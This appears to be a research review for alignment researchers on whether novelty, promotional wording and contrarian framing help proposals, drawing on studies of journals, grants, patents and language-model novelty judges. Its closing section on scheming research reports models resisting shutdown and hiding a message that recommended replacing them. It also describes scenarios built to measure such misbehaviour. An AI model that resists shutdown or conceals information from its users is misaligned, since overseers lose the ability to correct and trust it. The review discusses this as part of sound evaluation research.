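Journals accepted 32% of manuscripts overall. The acceptance rate was 5.9 percentage points higher for the most novel fifth than for the least novel fifth, after adjusting for other features. Conventionality made a larger difference, 19.9 points in favour of more conventional papers, although less conventional papers did better at *Cell*.

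Much of the preference for novelty seems to have come from editors. They sent the most novel fifth of submissions out for review 5.6 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth. Across all the journals with data on outside reviewers, recommendations were not strongly related to novelty, though reviewers for the physical science journals did favour it. When reviewers were equally enthusiastic about two papers, the more novel one was still more likely to be accepted.

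Alignment authors may well benefit from presenting a new idea alongside plenty of familiar work, as this result could suggest, but the study doesn't test that. Papers that mostly cite familiar combinations may also differ in content, so adding conventional references to an unusual paper might achieve nothing.

### Why the results differ

In these studies, novelty hurt when reviewers judged plans, as at the medical school and in Switzerland, and helped when they could see results from finished work, as at the journals and the NIH.

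Teplitskiy and colleagues mention a theory by Kevin Gross and Carl Bergstrom that would explain this. On this theory, reviewers have good reason to be sceptical of novel ideas, but results can persuade them. Suppose a reviewer gives a novel idea a 10% chance of being right and a conventional one 50%, and thinks the novel idea would be worth twice as much if right. At the proposal stage, the conventional idea is the better bet, since 0.5 × 1 is more than 0.1 × 2. Now suppose both projects produce results that are 50 times as likely if the idea is right as if it is wrong. The chances rise to about 85% and 98%, and the novel idea becomes the better bet, since 0.85 × 2 is more than 0.98 × 1.

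The reviewer in this example makes no mistake at either stage. If real reviewers reason this way, their lower marks for novel plans aren't strictly a novelty penalty, because the plans are less promising on the available evidence. The medical-school study can't rule this out. It found that perceived feasibility explained little of the penalty, but that is only weak evidence against this explanation, because an idea may be easy to carry out and still probably wrong.

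Other differences between the studies could matter. Journal editors can pick a paper because it interests them, whereas the medical school ranked proposals by their average score. Authors may also send a top journal only their best novel work. Whether reviewers knew who the applicants were doesn't explain the pattern well, because they knew both in Switzerland, where novel scientists did worse, and at the NIH, where novel work did better. There are too few studies to be sure which differences matter, but the one between plans and finished work is the most promising explanation.

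Research agendas are plans, so the evidence from the medical school and Switzerland is more relevant to them than the evidence from journals. Alignment papers with experiments are closer to what the journals judged. Researchers with an unfamiliar agenda therefore have a good reason to complete a small part of it before asking for several years of funding. The fault-planting group could test its estimate on a single team of agents in a few weeks, but someone with a theoretical agenda may have nothing comparable to show.

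Even good results may not be recognised quickly. According to Teplitskiy and colleagues, a large analysis by Wang, Veugelers and Stephan found that novel papers took longer to gain citations and appeared in journals with lower impact factors (fewer citations per paper on average). This seems to conflict with the journals' preference for novelty, but both findings could be correct because Wang's team studied only published papers and used a stricter definition of novelty. If the delay also occurs in alignment, a funder that decides on renewals by counting citations after a year or two will drop some novel agendas too early. Alignment researchers respond to forum posts within days, which may shorten the delay, but only for work they notice.

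### Novelty scores at a machine-learning conference

The obvious way to study reviewers closer to alignment is through their novelty scores. In 2022 and 2023, ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, asked reviewers to rate each paper's technical novelty and significance separately from its empirical novelty and significance. Liu and Zhai examined whether these ratings could serve as a standard for checking automated measures.

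The sample for each rating, technical novelty and empirical novelty, was the 100 highest-rated and 100 lowest-rated papers on which reviewers largely agreed. High-rated papers were accepted by ICLR and low-rated papers were not in 93.5% of cases for technical novelty and 97.0% for empirical novelty. The match would probably be weaker for papers with less extreme ratings.

One automated system used a language model to compare a paper with related work, and its scores correlated with reviewers' ratings at 0.69 and 0.58. When Liu and Zhai replaced the related work with that of a random other paper, the correlations barely changed. When they looked only at accepted papers, the correlations disappeared. They concluded that the system was mostly rating overall quality from the title and abstract, since the wrong literature would have given it little basis for judging novelty.

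Such ratings are poor evidence of whether reviewers reward novelty. Reviewers may accept a paper because it is novel, or they may call it unoriginal because they dislike it for other reasons. The form also asked about novelty and significance in one question, which makes the ratings harder to interpret.

No one seems to have run an experiment on alignment proposals like the one at the medical school. A funder could run a small one by having one group of reviewers rate novelty and another rate merit, so that a reviewer who disliked a proposal couldn't lower both scores.

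## Whether promotional wording helps

A reviewer who marks down a novel proposal may be reacting to the idea or to how the author describes it. Promotional language is the easiest part of the description to study because researchers can count the words. If the fault-planting group offered "a groundbreaking method for estimating missed faults", it could delete "groundbreaking" without losing any information. Whether the group should delete it depends on how readers respond to such words, and the evidence is mixed.

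### The spread of "novel"

Vinkers, Tijdink and Otte (2015), in *Use of positive and negative words in scientific PubMed abstracts*, searched PubMed for 25 positive words, including "novel", "robust" and "unprecedented". The share of records containing at least one of them rose from about 2.0% in the late 1970s to 17.5% in 2014. Neutral words such as "blood" and "patient" didn't become more common, and the positive words became only 46% more common in books. Vinkers and his colleagues suspected that scientists exaggerate to get published, though they couldn't rule out that science had improved. The Scientist quoted Vinkers as saying that there is no distinction if everything is "robust" and "novel".

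Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2022), in *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts*, studied 901,717 abstracts of grant applications that the NIH funded between 1985 and 2020. They read examples of adjectives whose frequency had changed, and counted an adjective as promotional if, in more than 30% of the examples, they could remove it or use a neutral word without changing the information. The share of abstracts with at least one of the resulting 139 adjectives rose from 72% to 97%. "Novel" gained the most, while "important" and "major" became less common. *Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts of Publications* reports a similar count for 2.4 million abstracts of papers from NIH-funded research, in which "novel" rose by 803%.

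Applicants have an obvious reason to use promotional wording, since the NIH tells reviewers to score "innovation" and "significance". But the archive contains only successful applications, so it can't show whether the wording helped.

Most later studies use the same list of 139 words, which includes "international", "senior", "experienced" and "multidisciplinary". These words can simply describe a project, and *Hype or not?* (2025) points out that deciding whether a word is promotional requires judging its context. A count of listed words therefore reflects both how much authors praise their work and what kind of project they have.

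### Grants and citations

Researchers need rejected applications as well as funded ones to find out whether promotional wording helps. In *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science*, Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024) obtained 13,520 applications to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder in Denmark that had funded 16.8% of them. They also obtained 3,210 applications to the NIH and the US National Science Foundation from researchers at one university.

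The median application contained about one promotional word per hundred. At the Danish foundation, each additional promotional word per hundred was associated with 46% higher odds of funding. An application with the median amount had a predicted 14.8% chance of funding, and one with twice as much had about 20%. The team adjusted for the applicant's age, gender, publications, citations and earlier grants, and for the application's length, readability, subject, year and requested amount. The link was in the same direction but somewhat weaker in the American applications. In *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2024), largely the same team, found a similar link in more than 11,000 biomedical applications. They wrote that they didn't know the mechanism and asked for causal studies.

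Promotional applications to the Danish foundation also cited more unusual combinations of journals, a common measure of novelty. The funded ones led to papers in journals with higher impact factors. Peng and colleagues call this predicted citation impact, because many of the papers were too recent for citation counts.

Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific publications that use promotional language in the abstract receive more citations*, counted citations for 136,615 papers in *Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS*. Two more promotional words in an average abstract were associated with 9% more citations a year, after adjusting for features such as the journal, year, field and number of authors. They did not measure each paper's quality or novelty. The link with citations has weakened over the years, as we would expect if researchers had got used to the words, but the link with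 attention on social media and in the news has strengthened.

### Patents

Patent examiners seem to respond the opposite way. In *Unintended Negative Impacts of Promotional Language in Patent Evaluation*, Zhao, Zhang and Peng (2026) studied 2,748,927 US patent applications filed between 2010 and 2023. They dropped four words from the list of promotional words because patents often use them literally, as in "private key" and "top layer". They then matched the most promotional fifth of applications with similar ones from the least promotional fifth. Examiners granted the less promotional applications 5.5 percentage points more often.

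But promotional words were also associated with higher novelty, measured by unusual combinations of technology codes, and with more citations for granted patents. These findings are compatible with the penalty, which was found by comparing applications with similar measured novelty. Inventors may use slightly more promotional language for unusual inventions, while examiners respond less favorably to it at every level of novelty.

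The link with novelty is very small. One more promotional word per hundred went with a rise of 0.37 percentile points in novelty and 1.45 in citations over three years. Even a tiny difference is statistically significant in a sample this large, but an examiner couldn't use a difference this small to pick out a novel invention. The citation result may also come from the penalty. If promotional applications have to meet a higher standard, those that pass will be better on average, even if the wording has nothing to do with quality. So I think Zhao and colleagues go too far in calling these words "a genuine marker of high-value innovation" and suggesting that examiners may be screening out the most promising inventions.

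A funder with limited money has to guess what each plan might achieve, so a show of ambition may help an applicant. A patent examiner compares specific claims with earlier patents and can grant every application that meets the legal standard. The word "revolutionary" doesn't help with that comparison, and it may make the examiner suspect that the applicant is exaggerating a routine advance. In alignment, a grantmaker choosing between agendas is more like the funder, while a conference reviewer checking a method against earlier papers is more like the examiner.

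Some details don't fit this account well. The least experienced examiners penalised promotional wording most, while the most experienced fifth slightly favoured it. Zhao and colleagues think experienced examiners look past the wording, but then we would expect no relationship rather than a positive one. Patents with more promotional wording were also less likely to change owners, and rejected applications with more of it were less likely to win on appeal. Examiners don't make either of those decisions, so perhaps buyers and appeal judges dislike the words too, or perhaps the applications had weaknesses that the study didn't measure.

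### What authors promote and what reviewers praise

*Examining the Cognitive Gap Between Authors and Peer Reviewers* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) compared authors' claims of novelty with reviewers' comments on 15,328 papers that *Nature Communications* published between 2016 and 2021. Yang and Zhang used a language model to find sentences in each introduction that promoted a new theory, method or result. They found 38,561 sentences in the reviews that assessed novelty, using other software.

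Authors and reviewers both concentrated on results. If we count each paper once for every kind of novelty it promoted, 56% of the authors' claims were about results, 24% about theory and 19% about methods. The shares for reviewers' sentences were 50%, 22% and 28%, so reviewers paid somewhat more attention to methods. Only 49% of the papers that promoted new results received a positive comment from any reviewer on the novelty of their results. Reviewers openly disputed such claims in less than 1% of papers, but the sample contains only papers that the journal accepted.

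Yang and Zhang then divided the papers into thirds by how unusual their combinations of cited journals were. In the most novel third, reviewers commented more favourably on the novelty of papers with more promotional wording. In the other two thirds, there was no significant relationship. The regressions therefore don't support the paper's conclusion that heavy promotion "backfires" when novelty is low. Even in the most novel third, promotion and all the control variables together explained only about 1% of the variation in reviewers' comments. Among moderately novel papers, reviewers disagreed more about those with more promotion, perhaps because moderately novel papers leave more room for interpretation.

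Timing is also a problem, because the introductions come from the published papers, while the reviewers read earlier drafts. Authors who got critical reviews may have toned down their claims before publication, which would make it look as if promotional wording led to better reviews. Yang and Zhang compared 50 papers with their preprints and found that the content about novelty was mostly unchanged, but they checked titles, abstracts and references, not introductions.

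### Persuasion, novelty or better authors

Peng and colleagues tried to test the simplest explanation for the results on grants and citations, that praise persuades people. They replaced promotional words with neutral synonyms, such as "different" for "revolutionary", and had a language model rate how positive the text sounded. When they replaced every promotional word, the model rated about nine in ten of the American applications as less positive. But the way they chose the words almost guaranteed this result, and no human reviewer read the two versions. A more positive tone also doesn't seem to explain the link with funding, because the model's rating stopped predicting funding once the team accounted for the number of promotional words.

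Millar and Budgell's randomised trial, *The Influence of Promotional Language on Evaluations of Biomedical Literature*, is a much better test. They took four abstracts from spinal-care journals and wrote a second version of each, adding phrases such as "carefully designed" and "this is the first study to". Chiropractic students then rated abstracts on a ten-point scale for novelty, rigour, the researchers' competence and how likely they were to apply the findings. By January 2025, 36 students had taken part, and the added phrases had made no significant difference. The effect on novelty ratings differed from the main estimate by about half a point, but with so few readers this could be noise or real. Students rating medical abstracts are also quite unlike funders choosing between proposals.

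*Expressive Punctuation and Subjective Adjectives in Biomedical Abstracts for Scholarly Communication* cites some evidence on the other side, from studies of "spin" showing that the wording of an abstract can influence how readers interpret the findings. But spin includes selective reporting and claims that the statistics don't support, so it can change what readers learn as well as the tone.

Promotional wording might also help because it signals novelty, if authors with newer ideas use more of it. Peng and colleagues favour this explanation, and their data link promotional words to novelty. However, novelty didn't predict funding at the Danish foundation. If promotional words helped by pointing reviewers to that kind of novelty, we would expect the more novel applications to have done better. In the *Nature Communications* papers, the correlation between novelty and the share of promotional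 words was only 0.02. These measures of novelty are crude, so promotional wording might still reflect originality that they miss.

It is also possible that confident or well-trained authors both praise their work more and do better work. This would explain why promotional applications led to papers in better journals, although the same wording may also have impressed editors. Adjusting for an applicant's record removes only part of the problem, because two applicants with equal records can still differ in the quality of the current idea, in their collaborators, and in whether someone who knows what the funder likes helped them. None of the studies of grants or citations rules out this explanation. I think some mixture of better authors and better projects is at least as likely as persuasion to explain the results, so an author shouldn't expect adding adjectives to raise their odds by 46%.

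### Language models as judges of novelty

A funder with hundreds of proposals might ask a language model to rate their novelty before anyone reads them. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) found that such ratings can depend heavily on how the question is asked.

The team took ideas from papers submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference. The novel ideas came from highly rated papers whose reviewers had praised their originality, and the less novel ones from poorly rated papers whose reviewers had disputed it. The team also had an older model generate ideas in a single attempt, and assumed these were less novel than the best human ones. Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic then judged ideas one at a time or chose the more novel of two. The team varied the instructions, the layout of the ideas, the amount of reasoning, the number of answers it combined, and whether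 the models saw related papers.

The instructions in the prompt had the largest effect. One prompt told the model that conference reviewers had found one of the two ideas novel and the other not. When the team deleted this information, GPT-5.4 changed its verdict on 55.8% of the pairs containing one human idea and one generated idea. Its accuracy on these pairs fell by 52.6 points, to below 50%, with ties counted as errors. On pairs of human ideas, the same deletion changed GPT-5.4's accuracy by about 7 points and Claude Opus 4.6's by 21. A funder who tested a model on published papers could therefore be badly misled about how it would judge other proposals.

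The team came closest to testing framing when it rewrote each idea as a short plan with a purpose and a mechanism. When models judged single ideas, this lowered the scores of two of the six by up to eight points and made no significant difference to the others. The rewriting changed the layout but not the amount of praise, so it doesn't show whether promotional language sways models' judgments.

Giving the models related papers didn't reliably help. One model correctly judged a combination of two concepts to be novel, but after reading separate papers about each concept, it dismissed the idea as a combination of existing concepts. An agenda that joins two literatures could easily be misjudged in the same way. Using a newer model didn't solve the problem either. GPT-5.6 Sol, with unlimited web searches, scored 11 points below Claude Opus 4.6 and cost ten times as much.

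These results weaken eggsyntax's suggestion that people who think they have made a discovery should ask a fresh model how novel it is, because a slightly different prompt could turn an encouraging answer into a discouraging one. Funders can check for this by rating each proposal with several differently worded prompts and having a person read any proposal on which the ratings disagree. But the prompts might all produce the same mistake, so agreement between the ratings isn't a good enough reason to reject a proposal unread. Sternlicht and colleagues advise against using these judges in place of human peer review.

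### The same agenda in two wordings

Nobody seems to have tested promotional wording on alignment forums or with alignment funders, and results from medicine may not carry over. Grand claims may now remind LessWrong readers of the posts about chatbot-inspired breakthroughs that they have learned to skip, so promotional wording could hurt an unknown author. This is a guess, but a fairly cheap experiment could test it.

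Researchers could collect 20 unpublished agendas and prepare two versions of each, one with promotional wording and one without. For example, they would call the fault-planting group's method "groundbreaking" in one version and omit the word in the other. People unaware of the experiment's purpose would check that both versions make the same claims and give the same evidence. Each reader would then see one randomly chosen version of each agenda, without the author's name, and decide after two minutes whether to keep reading. Those who do would rate the agenda's novelty and merit separately and write a sentence on what is new about it.

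The experiment would have to take place outside the forums, where readers see one another's votes and might come across both versions. If 30% of readers continue with the plain version, an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 40% would require about 350 decisions on each version. Seventy readers could supply these by looking at ten agendas each, though somewhat more would be needed because decisions by the same reader, or about the same agenda, tend to be alike. This seems feasible, since AE Studio got about 125 alignment researchers to answer its survey.

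The best test would start with agendas as their authors wrote them and remove the praise to make plain versions. Any difference in how readers respond to the two versions would then come from the wording. If readers of the plain versions still preferred the agendas that had contained the most praise, those agendas must have been more appealing for some other reason, such as a newer idea or a more capable author. Independent ratings of novelty could help to tell these reasons apart.

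The researchers should also put a serious mistake into some of the agendas to test whether praise makes readers less likely to notice it. If it does, funders would have a good reason to remove the praise before review. If praise only makes people more willing to read on, it might help good unfamiliar agendas get past triage.

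## Whether contrarian framing helps

Presenting a proposal as a correction of the field adds the claim that other people are wrong, whereas promotional words don't change what the proposal claims. This framing may attract replies, but readers may also decide that the author has misunderstood the field and stop reading.

### Denying part of what readers believe

In *That's Interesting!* (1971), the sociologist Murray Davis tried to explain why some social theories become famous while others, built just as carefully, go unread. He concluded that the theories in wide circulation all had the form "what seems to be X is really not X", and he sorted them into twelve types. In one type, something that seems individual is really collective. People thought of suicide as an individual's act until Émile Durkheim argued that it was, more importantly, a feature of societies. Another type reverses cause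 and effect. People assumed that someone's peculiar behaviour causes others to label them deviant, but Howard Becker argued that the label causes the behaviour.

Readers find a theory boring if it contradicts nothing they believe and absurd if it contradicts everything they believe. The responses below are Davis's, with invented examples from the group that plants faults in the work of AI agents.

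| Effect on what readers believe | Their response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confirms it | "That's obvious" | Checkers miss some faults |
| Has no bearing on it | "That's irrelevant" | Programmers in the 1970s disliked planting bugs |
| Denies all of it | "That's absurd" | Nobody can learn anything by checking an agent's work |
| Denies one part of it | "That's interesting" | A checker that reports more faults may also be missing more |

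Davis thought readers also want a practical consequence. If a theory gives them no reason to do anything differently, they ask "So what?"

The same claim can be interesting to one audience and obvious to another. Experts often already reject the common-sense view, so a claim that surprises them may sound like common sense to everyone else. For example, "we can fix alignment failures as they appear" contradicts what many LessWrong readers believe, but it may seem obvious to a software engineer.

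When an audience has no consensus, an author can invent one to attack. Davis described how a theorist says that two quarrelling schools share a deeper assumption and then denies it, which lets the theorist argue against both at once. In alignment, where researchers disagree about nearly everything, a sentence that begins "the field assumes" often invents a consensus in this way. Readers who never held the assumption will notice, and if Kaufer and Geisler are right that novelty depends on describing the consensus accurately, the mistake also weakens the author's claim to novelty.

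Davis chose theories that had circulated widely. He didn't look for theories that contradicted what their readers believed and then disappeared, so we can't use his examples to estimate how much contradiction helps. He called his purpose heuristic and said he wanted to teach people to write interesting theories. His own article opens with his formula, saying that people have long thought that great theorists are great because their theories are true, "but this is false".

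### An attack on adaptationism

Few scientific papers are as openly contrarian as Gould and Lewontin (1979), *The spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian paradigm*. They argued that an "adaptationist programme" had dominated evolutionary thought in England and the United States for forty years, and that its followers broke an organism into traits and made up a story about how natural selection had favoured each one. Spandrels are the tapering spaces left as a by-product where arches support a dome. Artists decorate them so well that a visitor might think the architect built the arches to create them. Some traits may also be by-products. "Panglossian" refers to Voltaire's Dr Pangloss, who believes everything exists for the best.

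In a 1993 study, Davida Charney had evolutionary biologists think aloud as they read the paper. The experienced scientists jumped around the text and judged its claims against what they already knew. Graduate students mostly read it in order and tried harder to understand it before judging it. The study was small, but the difference is plausible. An established biologist knows the people the paper criticizes and can check whether they hold the view it describes, while a student may have to rely on the paper's description.

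Newcomers to alignment who first learn about an agenda from a critique of it can't tell whether the critique describes the agenda fairly. Contrarian texts may influence these readers the most.

The paper got attention, and its rhetoric became a subject of debate. Sixteen years later, the biologist Queller (1995) called the paper highly influential in a critique of its rhetoric titled *The Spaniels of St. Marx and the Panglossian Paradox*.

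This tone has hurt other authors. In *A subtler, funnier "Spandrels"* (2011), a post on the website of the journal *Oikos*, an ecologist reported that a journal had rejected his attack on "zombie ideas", partly because the referees found its language "off-putting and arrogant". He still thought the rhetoric was appropriate, but wondered whether he should have been subtler. His model for this was a 1983 paper by Norman Ellstrand that made Gould and Lewontin's point as a joke.

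### Two books that joined fields and one that didn't

A work can also change what a field does by reconciling it with another field, rather than correcting it. Leah Ceccarelli's *Shaping Science with Rhetoric* (2001) compares three books that were written, according to a 2002 review in American Scientist, to reconcile scientists in opposing fields. Theodosius Dobzhansky's *Genetics and the Origin of Species* (1937) helped to unite genetics with the study of evolution in nature. Erwin Schrödinger's *What Is Life?* (1944) drew physicists towards what became molecular biology. Edward O. Wilson's *Consilience* (1998), written to unite the sciences and the humanities, was much less successful.

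Ceccarelli explained the difference by how each author treated the people he wanted to bring together. Dobzhansky described the work of geneticists and naturalists each in the other's terms, so both groups could see their own concerns in the book. Schrödinger wrote ambiguous passages that let physicists hope to find new laws of physics in living things, while biologists could take them to mean that ordinary physics and chemistry would explain life. Wilson told scholars in the humanities and social sciences that the natural sciences would extend into their fields, and many took this as an invasion.

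This reading is plausible, but Ceccarelli already knew how the three cases had turned out. Wilson also had a harder task, since biologists and literary critics have less in common than geneticists and naturalists. Ceccarelli's book came out only three years after his, which is little time for a new field to form.

Schrödinger's ambiguity would also be a doubtful model for a research agenda. Two groups can join a project because each expects something different from it, but a funder needs to know which of these the project will attempt. Dobzhansky's method is safer. The fault-planting group could describe error seeding to AI researchers as a way to measure oversight, and describe AI oversight to software testers as testing a program that may deliberately hide its bugs.

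### Complaints, money and recruits

In *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, the sociologists Frickel and Gross (2005) treated framing as one of several things a new approach needs. They wrote about organised groups that promote a research programme against the norms of an established field. They proposed that such a movement is more likely to appear when high-status people are unhappy with the field's main tendencies. They also proposed that it is more likely to succeed if it has access to jobs, funding and prestige, places where members can spend time with potential recruits, and a framing that resonates with the concerns of people in the field.

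In *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (2014), Luke Muehlhauser interviewed Frickel for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment organisations. Frickel thought that new ideas are necessary, but that the ones that succeed have champions who build networks and alliances. He thought scientists were largely mistaken to believe that the best new ideas drive science.

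Mechanistic interpretability fits the theory well. It had a dissatisfied founder in Chris Olah, funding from a rich company, fellowships that supplied recruits, and a goal that appealed to people worried about deceptive AI. An unknown author who posts an attack on the field may have only the contrarian framing.

Frickel and Gross based their propositions on selected cases and offered them as a starting point. Frickel told Muehlhauser that researchers would learn little about the general conditions for success from more case studies, and that he wanted comparisons across disciplines and countries. Until someone makes those comparisons, the theory is most useful as a list of other explanations to check before crediting an agenda's success to its framing.

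### Criticism and citations

Scientists can publish a formal comment on a paper to correct it. Radicchi (2012), in *In science "there is no bad publicity"*, looked at comments in thirteen journals and found that the papers they criticised had more citations than other papers. In *Physical Review Letters*, only 3% of papers received a comment, but the five most cited commented papers were among the journal's sixteen most cited overall. In *Physical Review D*, 15% of commented papers were in the top 5% for citations.

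This could mean that controversy attracts readers, or that people criticise only papers that already look important. Radicchi suspected that both happen but couldn't test this, because comments come out too soon after the papers they criticise (13.5 months on average at *Physical Review Letters*) to compare citations before and after.

Chen, Murray and colleagues (2024) made a better comparison in *The origin, consequence, and visibility of criticism in science* by matching each criticised paper with an uncriticised one from the same journal, field and period that had about as many citations when the critical letter appeared. They collected more than 3,000 such letters from *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* and the *Physical Review* journals. Over the next three years, citations to the two groups grew at about the same rate. The only exception was a group of specialised physics journals, where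 criticised papers did very slightly better, and that result could easily be chance. Criticism didn't measurably affect the authors' later productivity or citations either.

Criticism seems to be much more a result of attention than a cause of it. Criticised papers tended to be more novel than others in their journals, but in most of the journals, uncriticised papers with similar citation counts were also more novel. Novel papers apparently draw critics mainly because more people read them.

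These findings are about the papers that were criticized, but an author who frames an agenda as a correction is in the position of the letter writers, whose letters were rarely cited. In the first years after a letter appeared in one of the three general journals, only about 10% of the papers that cited its target also cited the letter, and the share then fell. The papers that did cite the letter tended to be on topics close to the target's. Chen and colleagues think most researchers never saw the letters, though many contained new data or a partial replication.

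A letter is a worse way to present criticism than an agenda, since it is short and usually offers no alternative to what it criticises. Still, if criticism in *Nature* goes mostly unnoticed, an alignment researcher can't count on readers noticing a correction just because it is one. Radicchi also found that comments had become much rarer over ten to fifteen years. He suggested that writing one takes about as much effort as an ordinary paper, adds little to a CV and may make enemies.

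A correction may attract wide notice without persuading anyone. Davis pointed out that people can still find a theory interesting after others have refuted it, and Radicchi's examples of famous controversies include cold fusion, which scientists discussed intensely and then rejected. Citations and replies measure engagement, so to find uptake we have to look at what people did afterward.

### Two attacks on the field from 2022

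In June 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" on the alignment forums. He explained in more than 40 numbered points why he expected advanced AI to kill everyone. He also wrote that the field was making no real progress on the problems that mattered, and he took it as a bad sign that nobody else had written such a list unprompted.

Paul Christiano, who then ran the Alignment Research Center, replied two weeks later with ten points of agreement and 27 of disagreement. He agreed with much of the complaint about the field, including that many alignment projects don't address the key difficulties and that people drift towards whatever is tractable. But he thought Yudkowsky had confused two claims. People may have to get alignment right on the first attempt that really matters, but it doesn't follow that they can learn nothing from experiments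 and failures before then.

Christiano also disputed the novelty claim. He considered the list mainly rhetoric or teaching, and said that his own centre's report on eliciting latent knowledge had already described at least ten difficulties of the same kind. Although this prominent opponent replied in great detail, he didn't change his agenda, and his centre kept working on the problem in that report. At DeepMind, eight members of the alignment team recorded how far they agreed with each of Yudkowsky's arguments and discussed the implications for their work, but this was also engagement rather than uptake.

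In July 2022, Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, discussed the plans of several researchers by name, including Evan Hubinger, John Wentworth and Neel Nanda, and argued that nearly all of the plans missed the hard part of the problem. He expected that an AI's abilities would at some point carry over to new situations much better than its good behaviour, a change he called the sharp left turn.

The most substantial replies addressed that prediction rather than his verdicts on other people's plans. Victoria Krakovna and three colleagues at DeepMind wrote two posts that year separating the sharp left turn into distinct claims and asking how alignment techniques might survive it. In 2023 Quintin Pope argued that human evolution, which Soares used as an analogy, gives no evidence for it. The DeepMind posts come closest to uptake, since four researchers worked to make someone else's idea more precise. But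 Soares had described the sharp left turn in a separate post a month before he reviewed other people's plans, so the review may not have prompted their work.

The people he criticised did not abandon their agendas in response, either. Wentworth, who later complained himself that the field avoids hard problems, kept working on his agenda. When Nanda's team gave up the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks in 2025, it cited its own disappointing results.

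### AI scheming and the apes that signed

The clearest case of researchers changing their work followed a more conventional paper. In July 2025, twelve researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), which criticised research on scheming, in which an AI covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The paper compared this research with attempts to teach language to apes.

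In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee, Washoe, who learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. By 1978 many researchers thought they were close to talking with apes. Then Herb Terrace, who had hoped for the same result with a chimpanzee named Nim, recorded and counted everything Nim signed. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without knowing it. In his longest string of signs, which was 16 signs long, Nim repeatedly begged for an orange. After Terrace published, funders withdrew from the field.

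Summerfield and colleagues criticized scheming research for relying on anecdotes, often lacking hypotheses and control conditions, having no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describing models in terms of human beliefs and desires without justification. For example, researchers have told a model to achieve its goal at all costs and also to shut itself down, then reported that it sometimes resisted shutdown. A model told to recommend one dessert, and also told that another was better, might waver in the same way, but no one would consider that dangerous.

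The comparison with apes is provocative because it suggests that the whole field could collapse, but the paper's argument is much narrower. Summerfield and colleagues wrote that scheming may well be possible and that the risks deserve serious attention. They praised several papers by name and answered eight likely objections. In Davis's terms, they denied one of their readers' beliefs, that the existing experiments were good evidence of scheming, and did not challenge most of the others.

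Hubinger, who works at Anthropic and had contributed to four of the criticised papers, answered section by section and said he was glad they had written it. He agreed that measuring how likely a model is to misbehave requires good controls. He thought controls mattered less in red-teaming, where the aim is to find one counterexample to the claim that a model always follows its rules. He rejected the criticism of mentalistic language, arguing that if a model is like an actor playing a character, researchers still need to describe what the character wants, because users interact with the character.

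Others told Transformer, in *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, that the criticism was too broad. Ryan Greenblatt felt "lumped in", even though Summerfield and colleagues had praised the control condition in his paper. Sören Mindermann, a co-author of one of the criticised studies, said the criticisms applied more selectively than someone skimming the critique might think. He also wished machine-learning researchers had more training in experimental design.

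Some readers did take the broad version. David Sacks, Donald Trump's AI adviser, said the paper showed that scheming tests were "effectively designed to grab headlines". Authors can't control who repeats a provocative comparison. Summerfield and colleagues had asked for better research because they took the risk seriously, but Sacks used their work to dismiss the research.

Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues cited the criticism as part of their motivation for *Propensity Inference* (April 2026). They built 11 scenarios in which a model could act against its users' wishes, for instance by hiding a message that recommended replacing it, and randomly varied 12 features of each scenario. Six features were strategic, meaning that they changed what a goal-seeking AI would gain from misbehaving, such as whether its goals conflicted with those of the humans. The other six included the date and the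 wording of instructions. They preregistered the study and collected over 600,000 samples from 23 models.

Järviniemi and colleagues also addressed a subtle version of the complaint about contrived scenarios. Suppose researchers adjust a scenario that threatens a model with replacement until the model misbehaves, and then remove the threat. Misbehaviour will probably fall even if the threat had no effect, because the researchers tuned the rest of the scenario with the threat in place. Järviniemi and colleagues saw almost no misbehaviour at first and had to adjust their scenarios, so they tested each adjustment on random combinations of features and random models.

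In *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, AISI found that strategic and non-strategic features explained about equal shares of the models' behaviour, though the split depends on which features the team chose. A conflict between the model's goals and the humans' multiplied the rate of misbehaviour by roughly 1.5. AISI concluded that earlier one-off examples were partly signs of genuine misalignment. Better methods therefore gave some support to the research that Summerfield and colleagues had criticised.

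Olli Järviniemi had co-written one of the criticised papers, on deception by a simulated company assistant, so his change of methods looks like a response to the criticism. He had since joined AISI, where the critics worked, and one of his co-authors had commented on a draft of the critics' paper, so conversation with colleagues may have mattered as much as publication. The field was also already improving. Summerfield and colleagues acknowledged that more papers were using control conditions and that some had registered analyses in advance.

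I think the results differ because someone who accepts that an experiment needs a control condition knows what to do next, while someone who accepts Yudkowsky's list concludes that most available projects are hopeless and has little to start on. This is Davis's "So what?", and an author can answer it by pairing each criticism with work that would fix the problem.

### Whether the author's standing earned the replies

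Perhaps none of these texts needed its contrarian framing. Yudkowsky and Soares were among the best-known people in alignment, and the critics of scheming research worked for a government institute that tests leading models. Frickel and Gross would expect complaints from such people to be heard. An unknown author who told the whole field it was missing the point might have received no reply, or been rejected by LessWrong's moderators, who turn away newcomers for attacking a position without making clear who holds it.

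Chen and colleagues found little sign that researchers with higher standing attract more criticism in journals. First authors with longer careers were somewhat more likely to receive a critical letter in *PNAS* and *Physical Review Letters*, but this wasn't true of last authors, who are often the senior members of a team. Working at a highly ranked university made no significant difference. However, every paper in the sample had appeared in a prominent journal, which gave it credibility. A forum post by a stranger lacks that credibility, so standing could matter much more there.

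Authors can get replies without running an institute. Stephen Casper was a doctoral student when his criticism of interpretability research drew detailed answers. He had co-written a large survey of the subject, so readers had a reason other than fame to trust him. His series, like the criticism of scheming research, gave readers specific examples to dispute.

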